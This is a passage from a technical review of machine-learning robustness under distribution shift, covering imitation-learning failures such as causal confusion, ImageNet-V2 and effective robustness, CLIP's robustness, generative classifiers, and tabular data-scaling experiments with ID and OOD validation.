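The exponential result for stable systems applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Roboticists already use more complex policies that can avoid exponential error growth, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or generate actions with a diffusion model. Behaviour cloning can also succeed if the expert's corrections stabilise the system and the recordings cover its possible states well enough. However, Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system may be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

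### Where interaction is provably necessary

Viano and colleagues identified another case by looking at what the learner can represent. An expert's policy can be complicated for reasons that don't affect performance, such as how the expert chooses between equally good actions. The expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the expert's policy, may be much simpler.

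In some two-step tasks, any method that uses only recordings needs a number of runs proportional to the number of states, even when the learner has to choose between only two candidate value functions. It may therefore have to see nearly every state. If the learner can query the expert in states it reaches itself, the number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions and not on the number of states. Some value-based methods that learn only from recordings can provably fail to match the expert even with infinite data.

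Their experiments fit this account. In four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both performed well in every task with 64 units, but got worse as the learner shrank. The new method, which combines expert queries with value functions, did well even at the smallest size. The tasks are small, but the results suggest that interaction matters more when a model is too limited to copy its expert fully.

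Interaction is also necessary when the recordings leave out the expert's actions. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a learner that sees only features of the expert's states cannot succeed without interaction, but can if the recordings include actions. A driving video with no record of the steering wheel or pedals is roughly this kind of data.

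### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

An imitator can also fail by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, the camera images given to a driving model include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. If every image paired with a braking command shows the light on, a policy that brakes only when the light is on makes no errors on the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes for a pedestrian. This is the earlier problem of two features that always agree in training, so more recordings from cars with working indicators would not solve it.

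The copycat problem is a common form of causal confusion in models that see several recent observations. The model learns to infer its last action from those observations and repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 300 frames of braking followed by 300 of accelerating. A policy that always repeats the last action is right on all but one of the 600 frames, or 99.8%, but in use it fails on every run because it keeps braking and never leaves the light.

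A thousand times as many recordings would contain a thousand times as many light changes, but the policy would still be wrong on only one frame in 600. More data can help in principle, because the light predicts when the action changes and the previous action does not, but the evidence is mixed. de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in simple control tasks and video games. Policies trained without it approached the expert's performance as demonstrations increased, while those trained with it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely, despite near-zero error on held-out recordings. They also cite a driving simulation in which a model given the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than a model without them, but collided nearly twice as often.

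Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying in six simulated robot tasks. In all six, past actions predicted the next action better for the imitator than for the expert, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move. Their remedy needs no new data. During training, a second network learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns to remove any information about the previous action that is not also information about the next one. This improved performance significantly, but the developers had to engineer the extra component and know in advance which feature was misleading.

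de Haan and colleagues did without that knowledge by using interaction. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then used expert queries or trial runs to find the subset that worked. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoided expert queries by varying the state in which the system starts, which helps to reveal which observations a policy should ignore.

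### What recordings can reveal about causes

To find out whether the dashboard light makes drivers brake, someone could switch it on by hand and watch. In causal theory, this is an intervention, a change that someone imposes on a variable from outside. Passive recordings show which things occur together, but several causal explanations can fit the same pattern. If a disease and a symptom occur together, either could be causing the other, and the two explanations predict different results from treating the symptom. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often they occur together, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. Extra assumptions, or data from a setting where something has changed, can sometimes provide the answer.

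Passive data may contain interventions made by other people or by chance. If the indicator bulb has burned out in a few of the recorded cars, their drivers brake while the light is off, and the model can learn that the light is irrelevant. Hospital records also contain many interventions, but doctors do not choose treatments at random. Suppose a treatment cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 5% to 4% in mild ones. If 90% of treated patients are severe cases and 90% of untreated patients are mild, about 27% of the treated die and only 8.5% of the untreated. If the records omit severity, a model trained on a million of them will estimate the link between treatment and death more precisely than one trained on a thousand, but the treatment will still wrongly appear harmful. If the records include severity, the model could recover the treatment's benefit, provided that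 nothing else influences both treatment and death.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed how much causal knowledge an agent needs to cope with many kinds of shift. The shifts change how variables in the environment take their values, for instance by fixing one at a constant or adding noise to it. An agent's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. For almost all environments that meet their assumptions, if an agent has low regret under every such shift, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. For small regret, the model's error shrinks in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy.

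The proof works by finding the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent flags patients as high-risk and scores a point whenever the flag matches whether the patient deteriorates. Untreated patients deteriorate with probability $p$. A treatment that always prevents this reaches a random fraction $q$ of them, so the best policy flags everyone as long as

$$(1-q)\,p>\tfrac12 .$$

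If an optimal agent stops flagging patients at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.8. Repeating this calculation with other variables fixed at chosen values shows how each affects deterioration.

The theorem requires good performance under a very large set of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. They also assume that the agent's decisions do not affect its environment, so the proof covers a classifier but not a system that steers a car. They expect the result to extend to such systems. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) covers sequences of actions, but it starts from a causal model and shows how an agent can use that model to plan without knowing which shift has occurred.

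The theorem does not specify how an agent acquires its causal model, and an agent can sometimes learn more from passive data than one might expect. Richens and Everitt point to a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. But if the training data and the available assumptions do not identify the causal model, no agent can learn it from them.

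## Experiments on image classifiers trained on more and different data

Image classifiers do not take actions, so experiments on them can study the training data separately from the errors that build up over time when a system acts. Researchers can also train hundreds of models on different collections of images and give them all the same tests. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and centre on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories such as "payphone" and "rocking chair".

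### A second test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build a new test set, now known as ImageNet-V2. They again took photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them using the same instructions. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images than on the old ones. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

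Chance cannot explain a drop this large, since the sampling error for 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to the old test images probably doesn't explain it either. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models matched their original accuracies almost exactly.

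"Harder" here means harder for the models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better on the old test usually does better on the new one too, which makes it hard to tell whether a technique helps with the shift in particular. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line describes the relation well:

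$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2 .$$

ResNet-152, a widely used neural network, scored 78.3% on the original test. The line predicts $1.11\times 78.3-20.2=66.7\%$ on the new one, and its actual score was 67.0%. Taori and colleagues call the difference, here 0.3 points, the model's effective robustness. In general,

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big),$$

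where $\beta$ is the line fitted to ordinary models. The last two columns below apply the formula to five of the models that Recht and colleagues tested.

| Model | Original test | New test | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | +5.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | +0.3 |
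| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | +0.4 |

The straight line misleadingly makes the oldest method look the most robust, as the top row shows. Later studies therefore stretch both axes before fitting a line, often with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, a line through AlexNet and ResNet-152 alone predicts 25.0% for Fisher vectors, close to the actual 24.1%.

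A model can have higher effective robustness than another and still be less accurate on shifted data. Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. The first model's accuracy drops less, but a developer who cares only about the shifted conditions should choose the second.

### More images of the same kind

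To isolate the effect of dataset size, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Models trained on more images were more accurate on both the original test set and ImageNet-V2, but their effective robustness did not change. Removing whole categories did not change it either.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*, a study of more than 3,000 trained models. On the probit scale, a line explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNet-V2 accuracy and 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on satellite images from later years. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. When the researchers varied the training set from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, the models moved along the same line.

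This is good evidence for the weakest of the three claims about volume, that more data improves performance under changed conditions. It also suggests how much data the improvement can require. On the probit line through AlexNet and ResNet-152, a model needs about 95% accuracy on the original test to reach 90% on ImageNet-V2. PNASNet's error on the original test would have to fall from 17% to about 5%, which would take some 60 times as many images at the exponent Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates both fits and ignores any minimum error caused by wrong labels.

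ID and OOD accuracy don't always fall along a line, however. On the tissue slides from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Correlations were also weak when they added certain kinds of artificial noise to CIFAR-10 images. The correlation is therefore common but not guaranteed, which fits the theoretical cases in which ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions.

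### Larger and more varied collections

Taori and colleagues also compared 204 existing ImageNet models, including 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust and 30 trained on substantially more data. Most of the robustness techniques did not make models more robust to natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2. Many had been designed for artificial changes to images, such as added blur, and robustness to those changes correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on new photographs.

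Training on larger, more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Gains were sometimes much larger, up to 29.1 points, on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

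Some models trained on 100 times more data than ImageNet gained no effective robustness. One, trained on Google's JFT-300M, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Another model trained on the same collection had 1.1 points, so the result depends on the training method as well as the images. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of labels may also affect it.

### The dispute over CLIP

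CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, had much higher effective robustness than earlier models. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their captions. One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training with a contrastive loss adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption get similar lists, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a photograph, the user compares its list with those for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the task.

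Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models lose 12. For a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, the straight line above predicts 63% on ImageNet-V2. With a 6-point loss, the model would score 69%, so its effective robustness would be about 6 points.

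CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested them one by one. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on these photographs with the captions and others on the same photographs with category labels. Both kinds had roughly the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone and changing the phrases used for classification each gave little or no effective robustness.

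Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They trained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give robustness. They labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for category names, and used those to turn the network into an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, against 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar. The researchers concluded that the distribution of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection.

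Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause of CLIP's robustness less directly, by citing the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a collection lie on the same line. That finding only covers changes in size when the distribution stays fixed. In practice, larger datasets also tend to be more varied, because a developer who wants 400 million images has to collect them from many kinds of source. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, and noted that the experiments by Fang and colleagues used models with low accuracy.

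#### Combining sources

If variety is what matters, combining sources should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this by training CLIP models on six web sources of 5 to 15 million images each, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Training on Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while training on Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on any of the six sources followed the same line relating accuracy there to accuracy on ImageNet.

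They then combined 7.5 million Flickr images from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a broad crawl of the web. The mixture's effective robustness was between that of its two sources, so for each shift it was lower than that of the better source alone. Using all 30 million images from both gave the same line as the 15-million mixture.

Their simplified mathematical model explains why size drops out. Suppose there are two classes, and let $\theta$ be the direction that separates them in the training data, with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the directions that separate them in the ID and OOD tests. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ measure how clearly the classes separate in each test. When there are many features and examples,

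$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})\approx\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}).$$

The cosines measure how closely the training direction aligns with each test. More training examples raise both accuracies but don't change the slope, which depends only on the training and test distributions. Mixing two data sources averages their directions, so the mixture's slope lies between the slopes of the two sources.

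Variety can still help a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because the mixture was more robust than the worse source for each shift. But collecting from more places also dilutes the data from whichever source best matches the conditions of use.

#### What counts as in-distribution for CLIP

Effective robustness depends on which test is used as the ID test, and ImageNet was not CLIP's training distribution. Suppose a web-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet, 80% on held-out web images and 60% on sketches. Suppose also that ordinary models that score 70% on ImageNet get 45% on sketches, while ordinary models that score 80% on the web images get 62% on sketches. The web-trained model's effective robustness is then 15 points with ImageNet as the ID test, but −2 points with the web images as the ID test.

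*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) is about this problem of comparing models trained on different datasets. The problem may account for part of CLIP's gain, even on ImageNet-V2. A model trained on ImageNet can exploit quirks that the ImageNet training and test images share. A model trained on other images gets less of that advantage, so it has less to lose when the test images change.

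#### Removing the test styles from the web data

CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on images from the web, which contains many drawings and paintings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by removing such renditions to build a training set of about 57 million natural images. It compared CLIP models trained on natural images with models trained on random web samples of the same size, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions (about 4.5 to 8 million in a sample of 57 million).

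Models trained without renditions performed significantly worse on them at every scale tested. Replacing some natural images with renditions, with the total held fixed, made a large difference to accuracy on renditions. This seems the strongest evidence in the dispute because it varies coverage without changing volume. It supports Halevy and colleagues in one respect, because a huge, loosely filtered collection does include many situations that nobody planned for. But it also suggests that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from training on those styles.

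### Pre-training and then adapting to a task

Developers often train a model on a large general collection (pre-training), then continue training it on a smaller set of labelled examples for their own task (fine-tuning), rather than using a model like CLIP directly. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with iWildCam, a task in which a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The fine-tuning set has about 130,000 images, and the OOD test uses cameras at other locations.

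They found that the number of pre-training images mattered most. Pre-training on 5,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as no pre-training, 25,000 images gave clearly more, and larger sets gave more still. The variety of images mattered surprisingly little. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, using four times as many categories made no difference. Pre-training on ImageNet's 600 categories of objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on its 400 categories of animals, even though the task was to identify animals.

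This appears to contradict Fang and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways:

- Ramanujan and colleagues varied the size of a separate pre-training collection and always fine-tuned on the same wildlife photographs. The subset experiments behind the CLIP argument varied the size of the only training set.
- They varied diversity mostly within ImageNet and within iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Even a fraction of ImageNet's categories contains many scenes and viewpoints. Fang and colleagues compared ImageNet with a different source altogether.
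- New camera locations are a different kind of shift from sketches, and may require general visual features more than examples of a particular style.
- Fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness that a zero-shot model has.

The wildlife result is also limited evidence that more data improves robustness. In preliminary tests, CLIP models pre-trained on 400 million images fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million, so more than 300 times as many images gave no visible gain in effective robustness. The kind of image also mattered, since about a million computer-generated fractals helped much less than the same number of photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more variety stops helping once a collection has enough. They also note that pre-training lacks this benefit on some datasets, including one of satellite images.

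### Extrapolation and bias

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose that this unevenness depends on why a model fails. It may have to extrapolate to something absent from its task data, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs. Or the task data may be biased. For instance, if 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model learns to use the background, a spurious feature, and will do badly on outdoor cats even though the training set contains some.

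They prove for a simple linear classifier that pre-training can help only with extrapolation. Let $w_{\text{init}}$ be the weights from pre-training. Fine-tuning by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, ends with

$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}}+\mathrm{proj}_{\perp}\,w_{\text{init}} .$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions in which those data never vary. If every fine-tuning photograph was taken in daytime, the weights that matter only at night keep their pre-training values. In directions where the fine-tuning data do vary, the result depends only on those data and retains any bias in them.

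Their experiments with neural networks fit this account. In one, they tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint predicted the category during training but not during testing. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to this shift, or to a change in how common each category was. The models had substantial effective robustness when the test photographs were upside down or had tints that never appeared in training.

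Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measured 55 pre-trained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-V2, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 points. Pre-training can raise accuracy by more than this by moving a model up the line, but the extra data left the usual gap between the two tests nearly intact. This is probably because ImageNet-V2 contains little that differs in kind from ImageNet, so extrapolation is not the main difficulty.

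#### A de-biased set of 64 images

If biases in the fine-tuning data are the problem, changing those data should help more than enlarging the pre-training set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut, and will then do badly on blond men.

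Researchers took 32 photographs and used image-editing software to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so that gender, age and hairstyle had the same distribution in both classes. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on these 64 images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour. Fine-tuning the same model on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. The 64 images showed only women, so the model had to extrapolate to men, and pre-training helped it do so. Models trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but needed many more examples to become accurate.

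In this case, a few well-chosen examples worked better than a large biased dataset. However, the researchers knew that hair colour was the feature that mattered and could edit it without changing anything else. That would be much harder with a feature such as a tumour or a road obstacle.

They also combined pre-training with a method that retrains a model's final layer on data balanced between groups. On satellite images, each method helped by itself, and using both helped more. The two methods corrected mostly different errors, which suggests that they addressed different problems.

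### A different classifier trained on the same data

More recent work suggests that the training method can also reduce reliance on spurious features. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared two ways of learning from the same labelled examples. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, how probable the image is for each label, and then picks the label with the highest

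$$p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

A discriminative classifier can get most training examples right by using a shortcut such as the background, and those examples then do little to make it learn anything else. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the features that define the class.

Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so pre-training data could not affect the comparison. The table compares ordinarily trained classifiers with generative classifiers. The generative classifiers are built on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, except in the text task, where they are built on a small language model. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, in new conditions, or both.

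| Task | Ordinary: ID | Ordinary: shifted | Generative: ID | Generative: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, with misleading backgrounds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (text) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

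Generative classifiers did better on the shifted test in all five tasks, but their effective robustness improved less consistently. On birds and satellite images, they lay further along the same line as ordinary models. They lay above the line for hair colour and toxic comments, and possibly for tumours, where the results were noisy. The generative image models were also much larger than the ordinary networks (395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary network), although enlarging the ordinary networks did not improve their results.

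Li and colleagues tested the effect of data volume more directly in a simpler experiment. They created data with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that was right 90% of the time, and many irrelevant ones. An ordinary linear classifier put substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of examples, whereas a generative one almost ignored it with only 16. More data fixed the ordinary classifier here because the spurious feature was wrong in one example in ten. But when the researchers made the reliable feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, so its advantage depends on the data. Generative classifiers built on diffusion models also require too much computation for practical use, since they have to process each image many times for every possible label.

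### Limits of benchmark shifts

All these experiments need labelled test images from the new conditions, which a developer often lacks before deployment. Without them, nobody can tell whether accuracy in the new conditions will rise linearly with accuracy on the original test images or scatter, as it did on the tissue slides. A linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on sketches doesn't predict how well a classifier will work after a factory replaces its cameras.

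The test sets are also cleaner than real-world data. Taori and colleagues chose natural shifts for which people had checked that every image had a correct label, but a deployed classifier may receive images that show none of its categories, several at once, or too little to identify. Benchmark scores usually count every mistake equally, although confusing two breeds of dog is far less serious than missing a pedestrian. Because the images are fixed, the tests cannot measure what happens when people change their behaviour in response to a classifier's answers.

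It is also becoming harder to know which tests are out-of-distribution. Nguyen and colleagues noted in 2022 that CLIP and several other leading models relied on internal datasets, and that their developers had said little about how they collected the data. If a current vision-language model does well on sketches, an outsider who cannot inspect its training data cannot tell whether it extrapolated to sketches or was trained on millions of them. None of the experiments here tested the vision-language models in use in 2026, so the measured gains of a few points may no longer apply.

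## Experiments that add millions of rows to tabular prediction tasks

Tabular data are laid out like a spreadsheet. Each row describes one case, such as a flight, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the airline or the scheduled hour. A model learns from past rows to predict something about new ones, such as whether a flight will leave late, how long a delivery will take, or whether a payment is fraudulent. Businesses record millions of such rows, so researchers can increase the training set from 10,000 rows to ten million while keeping the task, the columns and the test set the same.

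### Eight tasks with 10,000 to ten million rows

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026), Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko ran this test on eight real tasks. Four came from *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tables with dated rows. In seven tasks, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows. For flight delays, for example, the training data cover 2016 to 2022 and the test data cover 2024. The eighth task is to rate how well documents match search queries, and its test queries are distributed differently from its training queries. The researchers also set aside rows from each training set as an in-distribution (ID) control.

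Each training set is twice the size of the one before, from 10,000 rows up to 5.12 million, with a final set of roughly ten million where the task has that many. Each set contains all the smaller ones and takes its extra rows from the same source, so the larger sets add many rows but very little new coverage.

The table gives OOD scores for XGBoost, a popular program that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. "Error" is root mean squared error, so lower is better. Average precision measures how well a model ranks real frauds or delays above other cases, and higher is better. A random ranking would score about 0.005 on the fraud task.

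| Task | Measure | 10,000 rows | 640,000 rows | Full set | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search relevance | Error | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 21% lower |
| Weather | Error | 1.616 | 1.447 | 1.407 | 13% lower |
| Map routing | Error | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.159 | 5% lower |
| Delivery time | Error | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.538 | 3% lower |
| Cooking time | Error | 0.489 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 3% lower |
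| Market response | Error | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.3% lower |
| Bank fraud | Average precision | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.085 | 2.9 times as high |
| Flight delay | Average precision | 0.350 | 0.366 | 0.371 | 6% higher |

This is direct evidence that OOD error can fall as data grow. The scaling curves of Hestness and colleagues could not provide such evidence because they measured ID error. The same kind of formula, a power law with a floor, fits these OOD errors well. On Weather the exponent is about −0.18, so each doubling of the rows removes about 12% of the error above the floor.

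Training on roughly a thousand times as many rows made the fraud model far more useful but cut the cooking-time error by only 3%. Better methods also helped at every dataset size. On the Weather dataset, TabPack, which combines many small neural networks, did about as well with 1.28 million rows as XGBoost did with all the rows.

### How validation data choose a model

All the scores in the table come from models that the researchers chose with the help of OOD validation data. A validation set is a set of labelled rows that the training program never fits. The team uses it to choose among candidate models, and keeps a separate test set for the final score. For a neural network, the choice works like this:

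1. The team picks some settings, such as the size of the network, how far each training step moves the parameters, and how strongly to penalise large ones.
2. The program trains the network, pausing at regular intervals to save a copy (a checkpoint) and measure its error on the validation set.
3. When the validation error stops improving, the program stops and keeps the best checkpoint. This is early stopping.
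4. The team repeats the process with other settings and keeps the network with the lowest validation error of all. This is model selection.

Suppose a network that predicts flight delays has error rates of 20%, 18% and 17% at three successive checkpoints on held-out flights from the training years, and 24%, 22% and 25% on flights from the most recent year. ID validation would select the third checkpoint and validation on recent flights would select the second, although both were trained on the same rows. Early in training, the network may learn relations that hold every year, such as storms delaying flights. Later, it may learn that one airline had a bad record at one airport in 2018, which helps it predict other flights from 2018 but could mislead it in 2024.

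A small validation set can be enough for this because it only has to rank the candidates. With 10,000 candidates and 50,000 independent validation rows, by Hoeffding's inequality, every measured error rate is within about 1.1 percentage points of the true one, with 95% probability. With 5,000 rows, the margin is about 3.6 points. Both figures assume the validation rows come from the distribution the team cares about.

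### Where ID and OOD validation part ways

To see how the two kinds of validation differ, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small multilayer perceptrons, a standard type of neural network. They used 11 widths, giving networks with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. At each width and training size, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and they measured every network at 100 points during training. They could then pick the best network by either validation set without retraining.

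On the ID tests, larger networks did better on almost every task, and their advantage grew with the number of rows. On the OOD tests, more rows helped, but larger networks gave little or no consistent improvement, and about 100,000 parameters were enough on most tasks. A team that uses ID validation to choose network size is therefore more likely to pick a large network as its data grows, even though the extra size doesn't help in the new period.

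The researchers next tuned networks and LightGBM, another tree-based program, once with an ID validation set and once with an OOD one, using the same training rows and trying the same number of settings each time. At small training sizes, the choice of validation set usually made little difference to OOD performance, in line with the positive correlation between ID and OOD performance that is common for image classifiers. From about a million rows, however, networks chosen on ID data could keep improving on the ID test while getting worse on the OOD test. This was clearest on Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time. LightGBM mostly showed smaller OOD gains or a milder decline.

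With OOD validation, OOD performance generally improved or levelled off as rows were added, though ID performance was sometimes worse. So the extra rows were not harmful in themselves. But a team with only old data could see its validation score rise with no sign that the model was getting worse for its purpose. Sanyal and colleagues had shown how wrong labels and nuisance features can make ID and OOD performance diverge in this way, but the tabular experiments don't establish that noise was the cause.

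Similar reversals can occur without any change in the amount of data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the tissue slides from WILDS. They retrained the last layer of each from ten random starts, for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. Within nearly every network's group, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all the groups together, which may explain why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, but said it was hard to estimate how common these are.

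Teney and colleagues also argued that more data alone would probably not prevent the problem, because a larger sample from a biased distribution has the same bias. The tabular results partly support this, since the divergence appeared at the largest sizes. But they are also more encouraging than that argument, because extra rows from the old distribution usually still lowered OOD error when the researchers chose the model using suitable validation data.

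### The cost of holding back recent rows

Holding back the latest rows gives validation data that resembles the target data, but those rows are also the most valuable for training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared this approach on the *TabReD* tasks with picking validation rows at random from the whole period before the test. Random selection gave significantly better but less stable results on the later test data. Cai and Ye attributed the gain partly to a shorter time lag between training and test data, since random selection leaves most of the recent rows for training. They then designed a time-based split that performed about as well as random selection and was more stable.

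This need not contradict the case for OOD validation, because Cai and Ye changed which rows the model could learn from, while Rubachev and colleagues held the training rows fixed. In the fixed-row experiment, switching to ID validation did not add any recent rows to training. A team might get both benefits by choosing its settings on recent rows and then retraining with those rows included. Rubachev and colleagues suggest such refitting as a possible improvement but did not test it.

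Cai and Ye also gave models a representation of the date designed to capture trends and repeating cycles. This improved performance further, which suggests that part of the difficulty was how the models used time rather than a shortage of rows.

### Target-like rows as context

Developers train tabular foundation models in advance on very large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. For a new task, the model takes the labelled rows as context, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and predicts the missing values without changing its parameters. This process involves no tuning or early stopping, so it doesn't need a validation set to guide them.

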